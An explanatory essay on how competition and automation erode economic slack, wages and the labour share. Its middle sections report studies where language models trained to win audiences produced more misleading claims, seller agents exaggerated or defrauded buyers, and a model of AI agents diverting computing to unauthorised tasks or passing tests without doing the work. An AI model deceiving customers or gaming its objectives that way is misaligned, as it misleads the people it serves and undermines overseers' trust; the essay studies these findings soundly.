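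The argument is weak in assuming that a group with large families will keep having them for many generations. Children may leave the group, or the group may adopt its neighbours' habits as it gets richer. Hanson's conclusion holds if even one group avoids this. That is plausible over a million years, but we can infer little from it about the next hundred.

Hanson borrows the name "dreamtime" from Aboriginal belief. He argues that wealth now protects people from the consequences of their mistakes, so they can act on beliefs and values that would have ruined their ancestors. His examples include spending on medicine that does not improve health and having far fewer children than they could afford. Alexander counts the loss of surplus as a disaster because it leaves no room for art or scruples, whereas Hanson expects people living near subsistence to be "basically happy". They disagree partly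 about whether the things that slack makes possible are worth having.

### Workers that owners can copy

Human populations grow slowly, but Hanson has also considered software workers, such as computer emulations of human brains. Their owners will keep copying them as long as a copy earns more than it costs to run. The wage therefore falls until it equals the cost of running one more copy.

In the Malthusian example with *A* = 20, 100 workers earn 2 each. Suppose a copy can do the same work as a person and costs 0.1 to run. The number of workers then rises to 40,000, which lowers the wage to 0.1. In the original model, wages could not stay below 1 for long, because people would die or have fewer children. A copy needs much less than a person, so the wage can stay at a level no human could live on.

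How fast owners can make copies matters more than how fast the economy grows. The table shows income per worker after ten years, starting from 2, if the number of workers grows as fast as it can until income falls to 0.1:

| | Workers can grow by 3% a year | Workers can double every month |
|---|---|---|
| ***A* grows by 2% a year** | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| ***A* grows by 20% a year** | 10.7 | 0.1 |

Faster growth makes a large difference in the first column but none in the second, where income reaches 0.1 after about nine months either way. If workers double every month, *A* would have to rise 64-fold every year to keep wages from falling.

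Monthly doubling would also require enough chips and electricity. If factories could only double the supply of hardware each year, the number of workers could not double any faster, and *A* would need to grow by about 41 per cent a year to keep wages level. While hardware remained scarce, copies would earn more than the cost of their electricity, and the hardware's owners could charge the difference as rent.

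### Surplus that someone owns

In the examples so far, all income goes to the workers. Property rights change this. Suppose someone owns the land and hires a worker only if the worker adds at least as much output as she costs. Total output is *A*√*P*, so an extra worker adds *A*/(2√*P*), which is half the average. The table compares shared and owned land when *A* is 20:

| | Workers | Output | Cost of supporting workers | Left for owners |
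|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared land, human workers** | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| **Owned land, human workers** | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| **Owned land, copies that cost 0.1** | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When land is owned, wages still fall to subsistence, but half the output is left over. Cheap copies increase this surplus tenfold, enough to support 100 people at ten times the subsistence level. Hanson's argument therefore supports a prediction about wages better than one about total surplus. Who would own the surplus of an automated economy is a separate question, and people without property would have no automatic claim to it.

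Owners can also lose their surplus. If they have many heirs or copy themselves, each heir or copy receives a smaller share, and the Malthusian process starts again among the owners. A large surplus is also worth fighting over, so rivals may use up much of it in the fight.

Another reply is that societies will limit reproduction. A commenter on *This is the Dream Time* argues that people in charge will restrict it wherever it causes them problems. Hanson allows for this exception but expects coordination to become harder as people spread through space. A limit on copying software workers would have to cover almost everyone with a large supply of computers. A single exempt country that could double its workers every month would have about 4,000 times as many after a year. Restricting the supply of chips might be easier than restricting copying, because inspectors can visit the factories that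 make chips.

### Shelter from competition inside firms

Competition can also use up a firm's slack by forcing it to drop any spending that does not pay off soon. Alexander's *Studies On Slack* (2020) explains why this might make the firm worse at competing.

He imagines a planet of eyeless animals. An eye has three parts, which must evolve in order. Each part requires the animal to eat 1 per cent more, and none is useful without the others. If eating 1 per cent more means having 1 per cent fewer offspring, animals with only the first part lose half their numbers relative to their rivals about every 69 generations, and will probably die out before the next rare mutation arrives. But if a disaster has left the survivors with plenty of food, even animals with a slight handicap can multiply, and their descendants have time to develop the other parts. Some competition is still necessary, because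 without it a complete eye would have no advantage and would not spread.

Alexander sees the same pattern in Japanese carmaking. After the Second World War, tariffs protected companies such as Toyota while they developed new production methods. American tariffs were low enough for the improved cars to sell in the United States, so American firms eventually had to adopt similar methods. He also cites Bell Labs, which invented the transistor while its parent company had a monopoly. Xerox, also protected by a monopoly, had time to develop much of the modern personal computer but little reason to hurry, and other companies brought one to market first.

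These are selected successes, and Alexander admits that his knowledge of the car industry is limited. A fair test would also include the protected industries that never became efficient.

Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?*, found that innovation in departments of two multinational companies increased with slack up to a point and then declined. Their explanation is that spare resources let people experiment but also weaken the discipline that ends bad projects. Innovation may also partly cause slack, since a company may give more resources to departments that already innovate.

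A single competitor often cannot keep any slack without losing to its rivals, even if everyone would benefit from having some. A researcher who starts a ten-year project will lose her job to colleagues with more papers if her university reviews her every year. The university can protect her with tenure, and has reason to, because it competes with other universities over a longer period. Investors can similarly protect an inventor by paying her living costs now in return for a share of later profits. Alexander argues more generally that competition between groups can create slack within them if the groups can make and enforce rules, though he does not expect this to happen reliably.

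A commenter on the essay argues that the main obstacle is knowing which changes to pursue, rather than finding the time and money, because almost any random change to an animal or a company makes it worse. On this view, Bell Labs and Xerox succeeded largely because they aimed their research at their own businesses. Likewise, partial eyes on Earth were useful at every stage, which guided evolution towards complete ones. If the commenter is right, slack helps only people who already have a promising direction, and giving it to everyone would mostly fund failures.

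New technology can reduce this kind of shelter by bringing rivals closer. In Alexander's example from the strategy game *Civilization*, a player who spends everything on axes can overwhelm a peaceful neighbour nearby, but a distant one has time to build walls and develop better weapons. Faster ships would shorten that time. Online selling can similarly expose a local firm to distant competitors before an unfinished idea has had time to become profitable.

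### Longer days in jobs exposed to AI

Slack for workers mostly means time. A tool that does some of their work could let them go home earlier, but the evidence so far suggests the opposite.

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Time Use Survey, in which people record everything they did the previous day. The sample covers 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and leaves out the technology sector. The researchers measured each occupation's exposure to AI by having a language model compare descriptions of the occupation's tasks with influential AI patents.

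They then compared occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure with those at the 25th. Over the whole period, people in the more exposed occupations worked 2.25 hours more per week. The difference was 1.15 hours when they looked only at changes within each occupation. They also separately compared 2022 with 2023, using an existing measure of exposure to generative AI. After ChatGPT's release, work in more exposed occupations increased by 3.75 hours a week relative to less exposed ones, and leisure fell by about the same amount.

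The 3.75-hour estimate warrants caution because another change between the two years, such as the return to offices, probably contributed to it. A survey that Jiang and colleagues cite found that only a third of organisations were using generative AI in 2023. If a third of workers in the more exposed occupations used it, and nobody in the less exposed ones did, each user would have had to add about 11 hours a week to produce the 3.75-hour average. The estimate of 1.15 hours is more plausible, though most of it reflects older forms of AI.

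Jiang and colleagues offer explanations for the longer hours. Hourly wages also rose in occupations where AI made workers more productive, so some people may have worked more because each hour paid better. Monitoring also seems to have increased hours. After 2020, when many began working from home, employees in jobs more exposed to AI surveillance increased their hours by 2.2 a week relative to those in less exposed jobs. Self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them, showed no such increase. Employment did not fall in the exposed occupations, so people were probably not covering for colleagues who had lost their jobs.

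The effect of competition on working hours depends on who is competing. Jiang and colleagues write that hours increased most in competitive labour and product markets, but they call a labour market competitive when workers have little bargaining power. Hours increased less where employers competed for workers. Across the whole sample, weekly hours were 2.8 higher in an occupation at the 75th percentile for how well AI complements its work than in one at the 25th. This gap was 0.75 hours smaller where many employers hired for the same occupation, though that result was only weakly significant, and 2.9 hours smaller where vacancies were high relative to employment.

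Competition between firms in product markets seems to lengthen the working day. The gap was smaller where firms had more power over prices, by 1.55 hours on one measure and by a statistically insignificant 0.6 hours on another. A firm that has to pass its savings on to customers has less to share with its staff. Competition for customers can therefore reduce workers' slack, although competition to hire them can restore some of it.

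Greater AI exposure was associated with higher pay but slightly lower employer ratings on Glassdoor, by 0.026 points on a five-point scale. The ratings give no sign that AI had made work more tolerable, though such a small difference is hardly evidence of misery.

### Keynes's 15-hour week

In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes suggested that technological progress could lead to a 15-hour working week. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) reports that output per hour has since increased about eightfold, yet people typically work between 1,350 and more than 2,200 hours a year, compared with 780 for a 15-hour week. At today's productivity, 15 hours of work produce about three times as much as a 40-hour week did in 1930.

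In a preliminary working paper, Dasdan blames a coordination failure for firms not shortening the working week when productivity rises. Each firm can either shorten its week or keep the same hours and produce more. He argues that producing more is each firm's dominant strategy, although all firms would be better off if they all shortened the week.

A small example shows how this could happen. Two people run competing businesses, each working 40 hours a week. Customers spend $2,000 a week in total and divide it between the businesses in proportion to output. A new tool doubles what each owner can make in an hour, so each could produce as much as before in 20 hours. Suppose both value a free hour at $15, which makes 20 free hours worth $300. The table adds this to their earnings:

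| | B works 20 hours | B works 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **A works 20 hours** | 1,300, 1,300 | 967, 1,333 |
| **A works 40 hours** | 1,333, 967 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Both keep working 40 hours and end up with $1,000 each, as they had before the tool arrived. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a law limiting the working week to 20 hours would make both better off.

The example depends on customers spending a fixed amount however much the two produce. The customers get twice as many goods for their $2,000, which the table doesn't show. If they value the extra goods highly, the long hours are not wasted. Most workers are customers of other firms, so cheaper products make up for part of the free time they lose.

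The history of working hours is a bigger problem for Dasdan's argument. He cites estimates by Huberman and Minns that annual hours in industrialised countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000. Firms competed throughout this period. If producing more had always been their dominant strategy, and nothing had held them back, hours would not have fallen by 40 per cent.

One possible reason for the fall in hours is that people value free time more as they get richer. In the example, if a free hour is worth more than about $16.70 to each owner, each will choose the shorter week even if the other does not. Labour laws and unions may also have contributed. Dasdan cites Alesina and colleagues' conclusion that regulation explained most of the difference in hours between Europe and the United States, though he considers such rules costly and only partly effective. Still, the range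 he reports, from 1,350 to more than 2,200 hours a year, suggests that competition in the world economy leaves considerable room for choice.

His argument fits the period since the 1970s better, when hours largely stopped falling even though productivity kept rising. But people may also have preferred more goods to more free time, including goods that did not exist in Keynes's time. Comparing firms in crowded markets with firms that face little competition could help separate these explanations. If rivalry keeps hours long, employees of the firms with little competition should have gained more free time as productivity rose, whereas competition should make little difference if people just want more goods.

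### How rare perfect competition is

Alexander's and Hanson's predictions are most convincing if competition removes every sacrifice that does not help a competitor survive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that real competition is almost never so intense. In economics, perfect competition requires many sellers with identical products and costs, free entry and exit, and buyers who know everything about the market. Under these conditions, price falls to the cost of production. If any condition fails, a seller may keep some surplus.

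Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's examples and notes that the predicted disaster has often not happened. Many employers pay more than the minimum wage. Local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and most countries spend a limited share of their income on their armed forces. He argues that people who treat competition as perfect give up too much, because they believe they must make any sacrifice that could make them more competitive.

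In a follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz accepts that some markets come close to perfect competition and that a few are even worse for producers. Too many ride-hailing companies, for example, entered the market expecting to profit once their rivals had gone, so prices fell below break-even. Passengers still benefited from the low fares. He thinks intense competition can be a good way to produce standard goods for people outside the competition, but if everyone had to compete this way to live, nobody would have any surplus left to enjoy cheap goods.

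He also argues that a society without slack would be unstable. Its people would stop maintaining infrastructure and raising children, so the next shock would destroy the system and something else would replace it. This may explain why past societies did not stay at the worst possible point, though the collapse that restores slack is itself painful.

Most of Mowshowitz's evidence concerns the present, so it is a better answer to Alexander's gloomier descriptions of today's world than to Hanson's long-run argument. New technology can also bring a market closer to perfect competition by making products more alike and easier to compare, as ChatGPT may have done with freelancers' services on Upwork. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz concedes that the ordinary obstacles to perfect competition might not hold against artificial general intelligence or another very strong optimiser. He also accepts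 that shocks might no longer interrupt the process in a more advanced and unchanging world.

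## When what wins customers and voters stops being good for them

Alexander's third restraint was that firms and politicians have to satisfy people. More exactly, firms have to win sales and politicians have to win votes. Sales and votes are only measurable proxies for what benefits buyers and voters. They work well as long as the easiest way to win people over is to offer them something better.

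Suppose several firms sell similar gadgets at the same price, and each has $10 per gadget to spend on improving it or on its sales pitch. Each dollar spent on improvement makes the gadget worth $2 more to buyers, while each dollar spent on the pitch only makes them think it is worth $1 more. Firms that improve their gadgets win the customers, who get $20 of extra value. Then a language model makes pitches three times as persuasive. A firm that spends all $10 on its pitch now seems to offer $30 of extra value, so firms that offer a real $20 lose customers until they switch too. Once every firm has switched, none has an advantage and each buyer has lost the $20. Buyers still choose the gadget that looks best, but their choices no longer reward firms for improving it.

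Persuasion can also sell things to people who would be better off without them. Suppose the gadget costs $60 and its worth to 100 people is spread evenly between $0 and $100. A pitch makes all of them overestimate it by the same amount:

| Overestimate | Gadgets sold | Buyers' total benefit after paying |
|---|---|---|
| **$0** | 40 | $800 |
| **$20** | 60 | $600 |
| **$40** | 80 | $0 |
| **$60** | 100 | −$1,000 |

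A $20 overestimate raises sales by half and lowers buyers' benefit by a quarter, because the 20 extra buyers pay $60 for something worth $50 to them on average. Doubling the overestimate quadruples the loss, because it brings in twice as many extra buyers and they lose twice as much on average. Persuasion can also help buyers. If people had underestimated the gadget's value by $20, a pitch that raised their estimates by $20 would have corrected the mistake and increased their benefit from $600 to $800.

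### Platforms that users would pay to shut down

When a product's popularity makes life harder for people who go without it, buyers can end up worse off even if they judge the product correctly. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for this effect among American college students in summer 2023. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

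The researchers first asked each student how much money she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. A computer would draw an offer, and if it was above her minimum and she was selected, she would receive the full offer, so overstating her minimum could only lose her an offer she would have accepted. The researchers then asked how much she would need if they had also offered the other participating students at her university money to deactivate.

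Finally, she chose between deactivating all of these accounts, including hers, and leaving them all active. If she preferred to deactivate them, the researchers offered her money to leave them active and inferred from the sums she turned down how much she would pay to deactivate them. They told her that the other students would receive just enough to compensate them.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
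| **Average payment a user needs to leave alone** | $55 | $47 |
| **Average payment needed if others are asked to leave too** | $39 | $37 |
| **Average amount a user would pay for everyone to leave** | $24 | $6 |
| **Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave** | 60% | 46% |
| **Average amount a non-user would pay for everyone to leave** | $65 | $39 |

The result is weaker for Instagram. The median Instagram user would have to be paid $10 to accept everyone leaving, so the average is negative only because some users strongly disliked the platform. The Instagram figure for non-users comes from just 25 people.

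Economists usually measure a consumer's benefit from a product by how much she would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. This works if going without the product leaves her as well off as if it did not exist. Relative to a campus without TikTok, the averages in the table put the value of using TikTok along with everyone else at −$24, and of being the only one without it at −$79. She uses TikTok to avoid the $79 loss, and the usual measure counts the $55 difference as a benefit. The measure also assumes that TikTok has no effect on non-users.

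An agreement to leave together would not be enough for most of these users. Even if other students had been asked to leave, 72 per cent of TikTok users and 69 per cent of Instagram users would still want payment to leave. For them, this is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a coordination game. But the share willing to leave without payment rises from 8 to 28 per cent on TikTok and from 14 to 31 per cent on Instagram when others are asked to leave too, so an agreement could help a sizeable minority.

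A company can also profit from making non-users worse off, as *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) points out. If a new feature cost non-users $10 and did nothing for users, the average TikTok user would have to be paid $65 to leave instead of $55. A possible example is the green bubble around Android users' messages on iPhones, which may sell iPhones by embarrassing people who don't have one.

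These results warrant caution. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39 per cent of those who refused said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. The mass deactivation never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to join. Participants in the Instagram study had put the chance of reaching that threshold at 45 per cent on average.

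A four-week break on one campus is also different from a platform disappearing. Although 60 per cent of TikTok users would pay for the break, only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who preferred a world without it why they still used it, 40 per cent mentioned fear of missing out, but 33 per cent mentioned addiction, which could keep someone on a platform even if all her friends left.

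The wording of the questions does not seem to explain the negative values. When asked the same questions about navigation apps, users wanted to keep them, both for themselves and for everyone else.

### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a language model to win an audience also makes it less truthful. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 different customers, voters or readers, who each chose between two messages.

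El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that most of this audience preferred. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A further model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. The table gives the results for the version with comments:

| | Wins against untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
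|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. In another example, a trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also increased, from 27 to 30 per cent of Qwen's statements and from 23 to 25 per cent of Llama's.

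The percentages in the paper's abstract make the changes sound larger than they are. The "188.6% more disinformation" refers to Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, or about three more posts in every hundred. The 6.3 per cent increase in sales means that a trained model won 56.3 per cent of its comparisons; the figure does not measure actual sales.

Some of the results are also more reliable than others. El and Zou ran the check for misleading messages three times. In all three checks, Qwen's social media posts were clearly misleading more often after training, but in two of them, the rate of misleading sales pitches from Llama was the same before and after. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches increased again, by an average of 18 per cent, and populist rhetoric by 19 per cent, but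 false claims in elections did not change on average.

In 56 per cent of 925 comparisons, people also said that a product description by the trained version of Llama would make them more likely to buy than one by the untrained version. But they did not have to spend any money. Real customers can also look a product up, return it or warn others, and El and Zou acknowledge that real audiences may punish false claims. Armstrong argued that competition for votes preserves some substance if voters insist on a minimum of it, but the simulated voters saw only the campaign statements, so they had no record to judge.

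Related experiments support part of this finding. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also reports that training for persuasion alone can cause misaligned behaviour, and that safeguards can reduce it. *Toolflation* (2026) studied competition without such training. AI agents wrote the listings for twenty real software tools, ten that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect data from Instagram. The tools competed to answer buyers' questions.

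Although the agents had neutral instructions, their listings claimed more and more. With four of the five models tested, most of the added claims matched the tools' records, but no agent removed existing claims that its records contradicted. Competition may encourage exaggeration, but how far the claims went beyond the evidence differed about tenfold between models with the same incentives.

### When prices restrain a firm's own AI

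A proxy can also fail inside a firm. An AI agent that is supposed to write good software may instead spend its computing time finding ways to pass the tests. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy with this problem. Market discipline in the model comes from wages and prices, not from customers choosing between AI products.

Each firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. Its objective includes both the firm's profit and a score it earns from the task. When agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so agents that put some weight on profit have a reason to divert less.

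Diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that harms every firm. If total diversion is *X*, the probability of a disaster is

*q* = 1 − exp(−*ξX*)

where *ξ* measures how dangerous diversion is. A disaster destroys profits but leaves the agents' scores intact. The more likely it becomes, the less an agent gains from useful work, so it diverts even more.

In Pinter's main illustration, each firm has 1 unit of capacity, *ξ* is 5 and a disaster destroys 99 per cent of output. The economy then has two stable equilibria. In the better one, agents divert about 3 per cent of capacity, the risk of disaster is 14 per cent and people's expected income is 86 per cent of what it would be without any diversion. In the worse one, agents divert about 87 per cent of capacity, disaster is almost certain and expected income is less than 2 per cent of what it would be without diversion. If agents valued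 the score about 18 per cent more, only the worse equilibrium would remain. Markets could therefore appear to keep AI agents in check until a fairly small change in the agents' goals removed the restraint.

Firms in the basic model also install too much AI, because each ignores the risk its agents create for others. People would be better off if all firms cut back slightly. This does not hold generally. Pinter constructs a two-industry example in which more AI in one industry reduces total diversion.

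The model does not show how close the real economy is to the worse equilibrium. Pinter asked several advanced language models for plausible values. Their central answers, which are guesses rather than measurements, implied a single equilibrium with little diversion.

### Reviews, liability and AI advice

In the gadget example, reviews could work without exposing every exaggeration. If they led buyers to discount more than a third of what a pitch adds, a dollar spent on the pitch would be worth less than $2, and firms would go back to improving their gadgets. Like the publicity in Armstrong's reply to Alexander, reviews work best against harms that people can notice.

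Liability makes a seller pay for some of the harm it causes. If a misleading pitch earns a firm an extra $300 and regulators catch one in 20, the fine has to exceed $6,000 to deter it. US law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, and El and Zou suggest that the invented silicone claim could be illegal. Liability is less useful in elections, because divisive rhetoric may contain no false statement and voters cannot claim compensation. AI companies can also refuse to train models for these uses. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election material, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

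Simulations suggest that these remedies may fail when competition is most intense. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), AI sellers who had reputations to protect in an online marketplace made about 3 to 4 per cent of their profits dishonestly. Adding warrants, a form of guarantee, almost eliminated deception when sellers faced higher fees or financial distress, but during a price war deception was about as common as with reputation alone. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) notes that AI agents in earlier studies often became less honest when honesty reduced their payoff, and proposes reputation penalties that a marketplace could impose.

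AI agents could also shop on people's behalf. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested them as both buyers and sellers in markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as in car repairs. The AI buyers could see prices and kept them low, mostly between 2.7 and 4.7, compared with 5.2 to 5.8 in an earlier experiment with people. Buyers almost always gained more than sellers, whereas in the human markets sellers often gained more. But the AI buyers could not check whether sellers were honest, and fraud was often close to universal when sellers pursued their own interests or had no stated goal.

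Once an AI assistant chooses what to buy, sellers also benefit from writing descriptions that appeal to the assistant, as the seller agents in *Toolflation* did. El and Zou expect training on simulated customers to work even better in such markets, because the real customer would also be a model. An assistant that checked claims against test results or refund records would be harder to fool than one that only compared descriptions.

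Better information would do little for the students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok, since they already knew how it was harming them. Bursztyn and colleagues discuss voluntary agreements, taxes and limits on children's use, but they think their evidence most strongly supports regulating features that mainly penalise people for staying away. Restricting those features would make it easier to leave a platform without taking it away from people who enjoy it.

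## Whether an automated economy and state still need people

Automation could weaken the needs that have tied economic growth to people's welfare. Employers need workers, so they pay wages. Firms need customers' money, so they make things that people want, though the same need gives them a reason to mislead customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. Any one of these needs can disappear while the others remain.

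Suppose 100 people produce 100 units of output a year and earn 60 of them in wages. Automation then raises output to 1,000 while wages stay at 60. The labour share, the part of national income that people earn from work, falls from 60 per cent to 6, though no worker is poorer. People's welfare now depends mostly on who gets the other 940. The table gives yearly income per person. In the first three rows, ten people own all the capital:

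| | Each of the other 90 people | Each of the ten owners |
|---|---|---|
| **Before automation** | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| **After automation** | 0.6 | 94.6 |
| **After, with a 10% tax on capital income shared equally** | 1.5 | 86.1 |
| **After, if all 100 people own equal shares** | 10 | 10 |

The tax more than doubles the income of people who own nothing. Before automation, the same tax would have given each of them only 0.04.

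### Why pay can rise and then collapse

The example assumes that wages stay level. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what might happen to them. They divide work into many small tasks, which machines become able to do in order of difficulty. Producing anything takes all the tasks, and doing more of one hardly makes up for doing less of another. People concentrate on the tasks machines can't do yet. As long as machines are plentiful, these human tasks limit production, so they pay well. At some point, too few of them remain to occupy everyone. Some people then have to do work that machines can also do, and competition lowers everyone's pay to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

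If there are *K* machines for each worker and machines can do a share *Φ* of the tasks, workers lose their advantage once

*Φ*/(1 − *Φ*) ≥ *K*

With ten machines per worker, this happens when machines can do about 91 per cent of the tasks.

Suppose a machine and a person are equally good at any task both can do, and a worker without machines produces 1. If tasks depend on each other as strongly as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, their formulas give these results per worker:

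| Tasks machines can do | Output with 10 machines | Pay with 10 machines | Output with 100 machines | Pay with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **50%** | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| **70%** | 7.2 | 4.7 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| **90%** | 11.0 | 1.2 | 55.2 | 30.5 |
| **100%** | 11 | 1 | 101 | 1 |

With ten machines, workers' pay peaks when the machines can do about 70 per cent of the tasks. Adding machines makes the peak higher, and it comes when machines can do a larger share of the tasks. But once machines can do every task, a worker earns 1 regardless of how many machines there are.

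Pay therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment in machines. If automation takes over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, Korinek and Suh's formulas imply that pay grows by 2 per cent a year in the long run. Pay grows by 18 per cent a year if the automation rate is 9 per cent, but by only 6 per cent if the rate is 15 per cent, and it collapses if the rate is above 18 per cent. These figures come from parameter values that let a fully automated economy grow by 18 per cent a year, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

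In one simulation, machines learn to do everything within 20 years, and wages rise slightly before collapsing. In another, machines take five years, and wages collapse after about three. In a third, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages also collapse, but they start to recover around year nine, when there are enough new machines to make human work scarce again. Because these outcomes differ so much, Korinek argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that economic policy should be ready to adapt.

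Fixed resources make the outlook worse for workers. If land or minerals account for 10 per cent of output, each extra machine adds less than the last, and investors eventually stop adding them. Automation then outpaces investment, even if some tasks always remain for people. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages peak after about 10 years, and workers lose their advantage after 25.

### A ceiling on what a worker can earn

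*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that people know how to do all work with computers, using a finite amount of computing for each task. The value of that computing limits what a person can earn. Suppose an hour of an accountant's hardest work would take 50 units of computing, and each unit could produce $2 of output elsewhere. An employer will pay her at most $100 an hour, because above that the computer is cheaper. If the amount of computing in the economy grows tenfold, output eventually grows about tenfold too, but the most she can earn stays at $100 an hour. A better algorithm that needed only 5 units would lower that limit to $10. Restrepo assumes that such improvements eventually stop.

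People might still do much of today's work. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and live performance. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work because computing power is worth more elsewhere. But their wages for it are lower than the cost of automating it, because employers would otherwise automate it.

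As computing grows without limit, the labour share falls towards zero, though this could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a person took as much computing as their brain performs, replacing eight billion people would take between 80,000 and 8 million times today's capacity. If capacity doubled every year, it would reach that level in 16 to 23 years. Even if computers were then doing all the bottleneck work, the labour share could be as high as 50 per cent. Ten more doublings would lower that upper limit to 0.1 per cent.

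Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't lose from this transition. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so competition should keep their total pay at least as high as it was. This argument holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and the automated economy might outbid it for them. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AI would help expand the supply of both.

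Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call the gain to workers "much less assured". Restrepo's result compares the automated economy with one that has no computing, but today's workers already benefit from computers. The starting point matters because, in Korinek and Suh's model with ten machines, workers earn 4.7 when machines can do 70 per cent of tasks but 1 when machines can do every task, the same as with no machines. Thompson and colleagues also point to historical evidence that wages fall when automation takes over workers' most expert tasks.

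The speed of the change depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if computing is scarce, pay adjusts gradually and workers' total pay keeps rising. If computing is plentiful and the limit is the quality of algorithms, a breakthrough can cut an occupation's pay suddenly. Thompson and colleagues expect this to vary by occupation. They cite an estimate that, for many jobs computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

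### The labour share today

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 53.0 per cent of the output of businesses outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share was 65 per cent in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). If workers received 65 per cent of today's output, they would earn about 23 per cent more.

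The share is falling even though pay is rising. Over the previous year, hourly pay rose 1.0 per cent after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.1 per cent. Small movements in the share are unreliable because the Bureau often revises its figures. In August, Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) reported 52.9 per cent for the second quarter, which would have been lower than November's record.

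Pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income give a different level but a similar trend. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that workers received 49.6 per cent by this measure in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 58 per cent in 1970.

The causes are disputed. Economist Elise Gould, quoted by Common Dreams, says workers lack the leverage to bid up their wages. In Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*, historian Joseph McCartin blames the decline of the labour movement. Daily Sabah also cites the move of well-paid manufacturing jobs abroad and, more recently, automation. Economist Raymond Robertson also points to automation, according to UA.News' *Labor’s share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026).

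Recent AI can explain only a small part of the long decline. UA.News gives an average share of about 55.6 per cent for this decade, so most of the fall from 65 per cent came earlier. AI might have caused some of the last two or three points of the decline. If so, the share should have fallen most in industries that use AI heavily, including those where unions were already weak and foreign competition had not changed.

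### Firms that sell to each other

In the layoff trap, firms lose sales as they automate their customers' jobs. But firms can also sell to each other.

Suppose 100 machines can produce either 20 more machines a year or consumer goods of the same value. If people consume everything, output stays at the value of 20 machines a year. If firms make only machines, annual output reaches the value of about 770 machines after 20 years, but people have consumed nothing. Official statistics would still show rapid growth, because new machines count as output.

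In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he labels speculative, Alexander imagines how firms might stay successful while no longer serving anyone's wishes. In his example, a company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its employees want to support their families, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the employees with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each change makes it more profitable. Eventually its shareholders are banks whose only goal is growth, and its batteries power trucks that carry materials between other automated firms.

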